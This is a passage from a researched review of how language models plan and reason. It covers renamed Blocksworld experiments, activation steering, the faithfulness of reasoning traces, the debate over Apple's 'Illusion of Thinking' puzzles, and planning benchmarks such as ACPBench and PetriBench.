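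As the traces went on, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike. This convergence levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining single actions and began putting them in sequence. Over the same period, different actions moved further apart compared with the name-free vectors. By then, `attack` in one version of the problem was more similar to `plant`, the name for the same action in another version, than to that version's word for stacking.

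The vectors also moved closer to those from ordinary Blocksworld. In that version, the similarity to the name-free vectors began near zero and rose as the model reasoned, even though `pick-up` already had a suitable meaning. So QwQ-32B seems to form a representation of an action that is specific to the problem, whether or not the name helps. This is evidence against the view that a model handles the ordinary version just by retrieving associations with familiar words.

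The convergence doesn't by itself show reasoning. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B's traces to its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, the base model's vectors converged in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. Yet Qwen2.5-32B had solved none of the instances under the original Mystery names. The researchers conclude that large language models in general adapt their vectors to how a text uses a word. A reasoning model has the advantage that it writes a long text in which it works out what each word means, and it can then use the adapted vectors to plan.

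### Testing whether the new representations help

To find out whether the adapted vectors contribute to solving a problem, Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted them early. They took vectors from late in successful traces and mixed them into a new trace between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, wherever an action or fact was mentioned:

new vector = ⅔ × old vector + ⅓ × inserted vector

They rescaled the result to the old vector's length, let the model continue and compared its accuracy with that of normal runs. Researchers call this kind of intervention *steering*.

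The average gains were small. Inserting name-free vectors at layer 20 raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points across 14 renamings, and inserting them at layer 40 raised it by 1.4. Random vectors at layer 20 lowered it by 0.4. The rise from 33% to as much as 43% highlighted in the paper's overview is for the original Mystery names, with the layer chosen afterwards for the best result. Three of the eight average gains tested with real vectors passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but none would pass after a standard correction for making eight comparisons.

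Two further experiments support the same conclusion. Subtracting the adapted vectors from the trace left the model 2.9 points less accurate than subtracting mismatched ones. The researchers also replaced the vectors between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with name-free ones. The model did better when each action received its own vector than when they shuffled the vectors among the actions.

Some results complicate this account. Random vectors inserted in the first ten layers also raised accuracy. The researchers think these vectors disrupted the everyday meaning of the words, which would be direct evidence that misleading meanings interfere. In a smaller experiment with late layers, vectors for the wrong actions helped about as much as vectors for the right ones, so not every gain can come from information about what an action does.

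The evidence suggests that adapting to a new vocabulary contributes to planning, but the measured effects are tiny compared with the gap between 96% and 33%, and they come from one model and one domain. The main relevance to the renaming argument is that a model can start with an unhelpful representation of a word and improve it by working through the rules. A low score may therefore mean that this process was slow or incomplete, not that it never began.

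### Whether a trace shows how a model reached its answer

Researchers often rely on what a model writes to decide whether it recognised a domain or reasoned from the rules. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that nobody should treat such text as a record of thinking. Developers usually reward a model for a correct final answer and ignore the steps before it, so training does not directly encourage sound steps. The paper prints part of DeepSeek-R1's trace for one Mystery Blocksworld problem. The full trace fills pages, though the plan has only four actions. The paper also reports a study in which seeing a trace made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

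Much of the evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) comes from small transformers trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of A* search and a path. A* is a search algorithm that always expands the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Because every line of the trace records an exact operation, a program can check whether the whole trace is valid.

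The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The models had to write an irrelevant trace and then give the right path. Tested on new mazes of the kind they had trained on, they produced these shares of valid paths:

| Traces in training | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.0% | – |
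| correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| swapped | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Traces helped greatly in the mazes without loops, even when they described the wrong maze. In an experiment that mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy was lowest at intermediate proportions, which suggests to the researchers that consistency matters more than meaning.

Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes reached a valid path after an invalid trace. For mazes without loops, 97.7% of the valid paths had a valid trace. In a test with mazes of increasing difficulty, the share fell to 51.8% on the hardest. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy on the cave-like mazes from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of valid paths with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%. The same training left that share at about 98% in the mazes without loops, so rewarding correct paths does not always make traces worse.

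*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study co-written by Kambhampati, found that meaning matters more than the maze results suggested. The researchers trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the test problems included longer ones.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
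|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| none | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. The model with swapped traces solved most short problems but was nearly useless on long ones, and it did slightly worse than a model that wrote no trace. Here the content of the trace clearly helped solve hard problems. The result may differ from the mazes because a path has many steps, so a model can work some of it out while writing the answer, whereas these mathematics problems end in a single number.

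A trace can still be useful without being a correct derivation. When the first tenth of the sentences were scrambled in training, no trace passed the check, but accuracy did not fall. When the model trained on correct traces gave a correct answer, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time at 15 operations and 31.6% of the time at 23. Just over half of those invalid traces at 23 operations had sound arithmetic and syntax, and their only error was using quantities the problem did not call for. A reader who did not compare each step with the problem would miss such errors. Puduppully and colleagues say their models are too small and artificial to support direct conclusions about the best current systems.

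Larger models do use what is in their traces, at least when they answer questions about documents. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, in which the researchers replaced the right answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the models could still read the full evidence. But most of a trace's value lay in its final line, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the earlier steps led to that line.

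These findings affect how useful traces are as evidence in the renaming debate. When QwQ-32B wrote that the random strings stood for Blocksworld, its much shorter traces and higher score also supported the conclusion that it had recognised the domain. The evidence that it did not recognise the domain under the other names is weaker, because it is mainly the absence of such a remark. A stronger test would use a domain with new rules, which the model could not recognise from its training.

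## Longer plans and harder puzzles

Some experiments make a puzzle larger instead of renaming its parts, adding disks, blocks or squares while keeping the rules the same. A program with a correct procedure solves large instances as reliably as small ones, but language models fail more often as instances grow. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because small errors add up or because the models lack a general method.

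### How small errors add up

When errors are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the accuracy per step. At 99.9%, a model gets through 200 steps in about 82% of attempts and 1,000 steps in 37%. The Tower of Hanoi turns this gradual decline into something that looks like a collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
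|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | almost 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% |

A model that errs on 1% of moves would solve most five-disk puzzles and almost no nine-disk ones, even though it works the same way on both. By the same arithmetic, slightly better accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the length at which the model succeeds half the time from about 69 steps to about 690. In the Tower of Hanoi, that tenfold increase adds only three or four disks.

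Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a reasoning model makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them in its trace, its final plan is as accurate as one written at 99.9% per step. Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry it out. The models erred more often when the preceding text contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

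Some tasks may also be harder than others from the start. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI agents are equally likely to fail at any point in a task, just as radioactive atoms are equally likely to decay at any moment. He later withdrew that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because agents probably fail less often the further they get. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would have this effect. Suppose the error rate per step is 5% in half of all attempts and 0.1% in the rest. About 46% of attempts would survive 100 steps and 41% would survive 200, because nearly all the failures would come early.

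### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple presented the decline with size as evidence of a basic weakness. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles with adjustable size:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move *N* disks to another peg | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty square | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
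| River Crossing | ferry *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | merge two stacks of blocks, *N* in all, in alternating order | roughly proportional to *N* |

Checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the empty square or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, an actor can't be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are up to three actor-agent pairs, and three people when there are more. Apple's Blocks World has only three stacks, so a player can't use the usual method of laying every block on the table.

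Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and a simulator checked every move. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens.

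On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and they used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The models' reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but shortened again near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most of the token allowance was unused. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models use extra computation. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, disputed this in the essay *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. According to The Decoder, Chan thinks a model shows good judgment when it looks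 for an alternative to writing out thousands of error-prone moves.

The results also differed greatly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, and could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks. In River Crossing with three pairs, it went wrong at about the fourth of 11 moves. Six people and a boat can each be on either bank, so that puzzle has at most 128 states, while eight-disk Hanoi has 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training. Hanoi may also be easier because a fixed rule gives every move, whereas each crossing requires the model to choose passengers and check who remains with whom.

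### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most widely shared reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared the same month. It attributed the collapse to faulty test design and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later said the comment was a joke full of errors. Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" in a passage reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). Marcus cited the admission in Apple's defence in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But whether the individual criticisms are correct doesn't depend on Lawsen's intention.

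One criticism is that the models ran out of output tokens. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all Hanoi instances with more than 12 disks. But the collapse began with far fewer disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen originally put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that a model had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning. In the revised version, Lawsen drops this assumption and acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit.

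Lawsen then argues that the models deliberately stopped early, and quotes one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a later study that tested up to eight disks, found no truncated answers. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move in the middle of one. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 moves with ten. These early mistakes are evidence against the output limit being the main cause. Accumulated errors would also produce them, since a model that errs on 1% to 2% of its moves will make its first mistake after 50 to 100 moves on average, if the plan is long enough.

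The criticism of the River Crossing test is correct. Six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat under the rules, yet Apple's test counted models as failing these instances. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and noted that the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved. Lawsen also states that models scored zero for correctly recognising the impossible puzzles, but gives no evidence that they recognised them. In earlier Blocksworld tests, o1-preview usually failed to recognise that a goal was impossible.

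In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test on solvable instances only. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each, with prompts close to Apple's. The model had little trouble with two-person boats, including the three-pair problem that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve. It also reliably solved instances with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

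The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle can be solved without search. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so every actor stays with their own agent. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. The pattern doesn't work with three seats, and the model struggled most with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that five pairs are hard because they lie just below larger three-seat instances with many solutions, but by their own solvability rule, those larger instances can't be solved.

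The researchers also tested whether shorter answers would help in the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which they attribute to the puzzle's structure. Splitting up the plan avoids the output limit, but the model can still go wrong at any of the 255 moves that eight disks require, so accumulated errors could also explain the result. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without reaching the goal.

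### Length, difficulty and knowing the method

Shojaee and colleagues measured a puzzle's size by the number of moves in its shortest solution. Lawsen objects that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but hardly any decisions. This is a good reason not to rank different puzzles by length, and Shojaee and colleagues accept in their revised paper that such rankings don't predict which puzzles a model finds hard. But Lawsen's objection doesn't explain why accuracy falls as a given puzzle gets larger.

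Lawsen also quotes the Blocks World prompt as asking for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the checker accepted any valid plan. A model that followed this instruction could have wasted effort looking for a shorter plan. The revised paper's prompt no longer includes the word "minimum".

To show that models understand the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 each used fewer than 5,000 tokens to write a program for the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves to solve. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. The result suggests that the models knew the method. Because the program is a textbook example, the result doesn't show that they could work the method out themselves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that such solutions are probably in the training data.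 Chan replies that practical AI systems can run code, so there is little reason to judge the language model alone.

To test whether models lacked the method, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple added pseudocode for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. If the models already knew the method, as Lawsen's test suggests, the pseudocode added nothing new, and they were failing to carry the method out.

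The supplied method was also awkward to follow by hand. It solves a tower by first solving a smaller one, so a model has to keep track of as many unfinished tasks as there are disks. A prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a simpler rule that gives the disk for any move directly from the move's number. When the number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, gives the disk's position in order of size, starting with the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk.

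Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checkers Jumping, which models are less likely to know, and again found no improvement. They concluded that reasoning models have a general difficulty following logical steps. But the pseudocode for this puzzle tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to search, so the result is weak evidence about whether models can carry out a known solution.

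### Training on small puzzles and testing on larger ones

Outside researchers can't tell how many puzzles a commercial model saw in training, but they can train small models themselves. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, used Apple's four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 for training and sizes 8 to 10 for testing. Their models learned to predict the next state from the current state and the goal, then applied this prediction repeatedly. The best results came from T5, a language model with 60 million parameters:

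| Puzzle | New puzzles of sizes 1–7 | Puzzles of sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.1% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

In Blocks World, T5's accuracy fell only gradually, to 75% at size 10, which suggests that it had learned a rule it could apply to larger puzzles. GPT-2 has twice as many parameters, but it solved at most 25% of the puzzles at the sizes it had trained on and none of the larger ones. Mannem and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture. T5 can relate every part of the current state to the goal, whereas GPT-2 has to process the state before it reads the goal.

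They explain the differences between puzzles partly with the *p*ⁿ formula, since Blocks World solutions are short. That can't be the whole explanation for the Tower of Hanoi, where T5 solved only the one-disk puzzle, because even the two-disk puzzle takes just three moves. T5 also had few Hanoi puzzles to train on, since sizes 1 to 7 provided 42, compared with 549 for Blocks World.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports similar trouble for state space models, an alternative to transformers, trained to use an external memory. The models handled much larger instances of some tasks than they had seen in training, including graphs with 1,000 nodes, but generalized much less well to taller Hanoi towers.

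### Mistakes at particular steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a usable strategy for Checkers Jumping that avoids every losing position without search. They asked for each move in a separate request that contained only the current board, and the model had to return both the move and the new board. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were mostly wrong moves. In Checkers Jumping, it usually chose the right move but updated the board incorrectly. A typical error was leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour.

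Voting can correct occasional errors. The system asks for the same step repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability *p*, the correct answer wins with probability

*p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that requests one step at a time and uses voting to choose each step. If each vote is correct 99% of the time, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. The system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

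Voting doesn't help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, set to a low level of reasoning, solved Checkers Jumping in Pushkin and Abbé's experiments:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
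| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle at sizes 14 and 16 but none at size 15. A fixed error rate per move can't produce this pattern. The model got most moves right almost every time but failed at a few particular positions, where more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. Other models had trouble at different positions, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which moves are hard.

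When the answers disagree, the lookahead method has the model produce eight moves at a time and chooses the next move by a vote among the overlapping sequences. GPT-5.2 made the hardest move at size 15 correctly in 50% of attempts when it started from that position, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Some context can therefore prevent errors, although a long text full of mistakes can cause them. The method uses many tokens, about 43.5 million per solution at size 17, or 135,000 per move.

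### Counting squares in Sokoban

Models also struggled with long rows of identical symbols in a much simpler puzzle. o1-preview had solved few ordinary Sokoban levels, which can involve difficult choices and dead ends. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removed these difficulties by using a straight corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction, so the model only has to work out how many times.

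The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares, and each appeared in four orientations. Monti and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS 120B 32 attempts at each length, with one solved example and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Accuracy fell sharply when the solution took more than 25 to 30 moves.

Monti and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but they also trace most failures to miscounting the squares. Miscounting fits the task better, because a corridor offers no alternative routes to compare. A small chance of miscounting each square would explain a steady decline, but not why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at about 50 squares. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised something relevant.

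Token counts showed no drop like the one in Apple's study. Reasoning traces kept getting longer as the corridors grew, and in long corridors the models often repeated the same action or thought until they hit the token limit. Some failures were therefore unfinished answers.

Planning tools helped only modestly. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a correct PDDL domain file for Sokoban and asked it to write the problem file for each corridor, which a planner then solved. Accuracy still fell as the corridors grew, but more slowly than without the tools. Only seven errors in 320 runs came from invalid PDDL. More often, the file was valid but described the wrong corridor, so the planner solved a different problem. Vertical corridors caused more errors than horizontal ones, although rotating a corridor doesn't change the problem.

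### Plans hundreds of actions long

Corrêa and colleagues recorded valid plans of more than 500 actions in competition domains, which is hard to reconcile with a general limit of 25 to 30 moves. If a model made a mistake on 1% of actions, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would reach 500 actions without one, so these models' rate of uncorrected errors must be far lower than 1%, at least in some domains.

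The problem format probably explains part of the difference. PDDL gives every block or square its own name, so a model can refer to each one without counting identical symbols. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers for the same reason but did not test this.

These results contradict Apple's broad claim that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning. Models from early 2025 did collapse at eight disks, but that doesn't set a limit for later models or other puzzles. In June 2025, Marcus concluded that language models remained unreliable on anything unfamiliar. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that reasoning models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon afterwards. The article also describes research in which such models used superficial shortcuts to do well on visual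 puzzles, so a high score doesn't prove that a model used a general method.

The evidence that models use fewer tokens near the point of collapse is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens per request on Hanoi puzzles that were too large for it, but Monti and colleagues saw the opposite in their corridors. The narrower claim that a model can know a method and still fail to carry it out has stronger support. GPT-5.2 repeatedly got the same positions wrong in Checkers Jumping, even with a correct strategy and only one move to make. It was the newest model in any of these puzzle experiments, but Pushkin and Abbé ran it at low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have prevented some of those errors.

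## Where plans break: single skills, acting agents and impossible tasks

Pushkin and Abbé asked for one step at a time, so they could tell a wrong move from a wrongly updated board. A coverage score for whole plans doesn't distinguish between such errors. A checker can distinguish many of them because it simulates each plan and shows where and why it failed.

### Kinds of failure

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, used VAL to sort failed plans by cause. One of their domains is Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Suppose the robot and a ball are in room A, both grippers are free, and the goal is to have the ball in room B. A valid plan picks up the ball, moves to B and drops it there. Other answers fail in different ways:

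| Failure | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| illegal action | pick up the ball, drop it in B | the robot is still in A, so it can't drop anything in B |
| goal missed | pick up the ball, move to B | both actions are legal, but the robot is still holding the ball |
| malformed answer | pick up "ball 7", move to B, drop it | no object has that name, so there is no plan to simulate |
| plan for an impossible goal | the valid plan above, in an instance where neither gripper is ever free | the only correct answer is that no plan exists |

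The simulation stops at the first illegal action because no state follows from it, so the checker may miss later errors in the plan. In the last row, VAL would report only that the robot can't pick up the ball. It checks one plan at a time and can't show that every other plan would fail too, so testers have to establish beforehand that the goal is impossible. A model can also wrongly call a solvable instance unsolvable, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a false abstention.

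### Eight skills behind a plan

Even a detailed failure report covers only the plan that a model wrote. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) instead tests single planning skills, using yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from 13 domains. The largest models scored above 80% on a few of its seven tasks, according to IBM's *ACPBench* website. Because a planner never receives a shortlist of possible answers, *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) makes models write the answers themselves. It also adds an eighth task, choosing the next action.

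The benchmark has 130 questions for each skill. The table's examples use the three-block problem, in which C starts on A, B starts on the table, and the goal is A on B on C, but the scores are for the benchmark's own questions.

| Skill | A right answer for the three-block problem | o1-preview | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list every legal action | `unstack C A`, `pick-up B` | 44% | 0% | 5% |
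| give all effects of an action | `unstack C A` makes `holding C` and `clear A` true, and `on C A`, `clear C` and `hand-empty` false | 89% | 79% | 77% |
| find the first illegal action in a plan | step 3, if step 2 put C on B and step 3 picks up B | 26% | 70% | 53% |
| shorten a plan | leave out picking up B and putting it down again | 46% | 5% | 52% |
| choose an action that brings the goal closer | `unstack C A` | 80% | 78% | 36% |
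| name a fact that can never become true | `on A A` | 66% | 68% | 24% |
| name an action that can never become legal | `stack A A` | 12% | 13% | 1% |
| name a landmark, a fact that every plan must make true | `clear A` | 56% | 49% | 20% |

A program grades questions about legal actions, effects and the first illegal action by comparing each answer with a stored one. A list of legal actions is correct only if it includes all of them and nothing else. A shortened plan has to keep the remaining actions in their original order and still reach the goal. Llama 3.1 405B sometimes lost marks on this task because it wrote a different plan, even though that plan was valid and shorter.

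The other questions can have more right answers than the benchmark stores. If a model says a fact is unreachable and that fact isn't among the stored answers, the program makes it the goal of a new planning problem and runs a planner. If the planner finds a plan, the model was wrong. When the model names an unreachable action instead, the program uses the action's preconditions as the goal. To check a proposed next action, the program compares the lengths of the shortest plans before and after the action, which must differ by exactly one.

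To check whether `clear A` is a landmark, meaning that every plan has to make it true, the program adds a fact such as `never-cleared-A`, which holds at the start and must still hold at the end. Every action that makes `clear A` true now also makes `never-cleared-A` false. If the altered problem has no plan, every plan for the original problem must clear A. Checking an answer about landmarks or reachability can therefore be as hard as planning.

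Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models, and none was best at every task. Almost all did worst at naming an action that can never become legal, which requires considering several preconditions together. In Blocksworld, for example, `stack A A` requires both `holding A` and `clear A`, which can each become true but never in the same state. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers on this task, four relied on the fact that a block can't be stacked on or unstacked from itself, and nine were "None", which is correct when every action can become legal at some point.

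Some of the scores are probably poor measures of planning. Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 output tokens and the GPT-OSS models to 4,000. QwQ-32B averaged far more than 1,000 on four-block problems, so a reasoning model could easily reach the limit before answering. GPT-OSS 120B scored 79% for predicting the effects of actions but zero for listing legal ones. The zero looks odd and may be due to its answer format or the token limit. When o1-preview misplaced the first illegal action, it was off by one step in 86% of cases, in either direction. It may often have found the right action and miscounted its position.

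### Two abilities instead of one

Uneven scores could mean that some questions are harder, or that planning draws on separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

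Their test-takers were eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with at most 27 billion parameters. Most of the models answered the ACPBench Hard questions in three ways: directly, with a chain of thought, and as an agent that kept notes on its search in files. In the version of the theory that fitted best, each test-taker has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question has two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

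P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each factor lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. Because the formula multiplies them, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model's first ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 3, but its second falls short by 2. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%. Raising the first ability by another 3 raises that chance only to 12%. If the formula added the two abilities instead, the same improvement would raise the chance from 73% to 98%.

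Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It matters most for listing legal actions, predicting effects and finding an illegal step. The second, structural enumeration, matters most for identifying landmarks and working out which facts can ever become true and which actions can ever become legal. The next table shows how the estimated abilities changed with model size and answering method.

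| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| model size (per unit of its logarithm) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| chain of thought instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| agent with note files instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Larger models and longer reasoning thus helped with judging actions and their effects, but hardly with judging what is reachable. With a chain of thought and a much higher token limit, Qwen3.5-27B found the first illegal action in 93.1% of plans, far more often than o1-preview had under the original limit. But it succeeded in only 6.9% of cases at naming an action that can never become legal.

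The evidence for two abilities is reasonable but not overwhelming. The two-ability formula predicted 86.1% of the answers the researchers had held back, compared with 84.7% for a single-ability formula. Progress was also hard to detect on the questions about impossible actions, where the average score was 2.9%. When the same questions came with four possible answers, accuracy rose to about 66%, compared with 25% for guessing, so much of the difficulty lies in finding a candidate answer rather than judging one.

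Further experiments with Qwen3.5-27B tested that explanation. Adding a complete list of reachable facts to the prompt raised the model's accuracy at naming an unreachable fact from 55.4% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and an incomplete list lowered accuracy to 36.9%. Asking the model to write a program that enumerates the states also lowered accuracy, mainly because the programs described the problem incorrectly. The final answer was right in all 325 cases where the program enumerated the states correctly.

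Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read an enumeration but can't produce one. That fits the results on questions about facts, but it fits those on questions about actions much less well, because a list of all reachable actions raised accuracy only from 6.9% to 10.0%. Landmark scores did not improve. Something besides enumeration must be limiting the model on those tasks.

The model made a different kind of error in one Logistics problem, where it had to name an action that could never become legal, such as unloading a parcel from an aeroplane at a place without an airport. It chose a flight between two airports, which was legal from the start. The problem listed the airports, but the model inferred them from the aeroplane's location. It noted that it should check for others but never did.

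Results from larger models suggest that the weakness is not a general limit. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about Petri nets, networks in which transitions move tokens between places. A transition is much like an action because it can fire only when its input places hold enough tokens. Half of the questions have yes-or-no answers and set no limit on the number of steps, such as whether a transition can ever fire or whether the net can reach a deadlock, a state in which no transition can fire. The rest have numerical answers, such as how many states the net can reach within a given number of steps.

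| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, very high | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, very high | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 84.3% | 70.0% | 58.1% |

Guessing would score about 25% overall. At very high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.9% on the questions of medium difficulty. Even if it answered every numerical question correctly, that total implies at least 81.8% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. So at least one frontier model of 2026 can often work out what is possible in the long run. The large gains from extra effort also contrast with the flat results for small models, although the totals include questions that aren't about reachability.

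### Planning in advance and acting step by step

In the tests so far, the model only has to give an answer. An agent has to act, and it can look at the results before acting again. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared answering with acting on the same 50 tasks, ten each in Blocksworld, Gripper, Logistics and two new domains. In one new domain the task is to assign internet traffic to servers, and in the other it is to assign patients to hospital beds. Forty tasks were solvable, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 actions, and ten were unsolvable.

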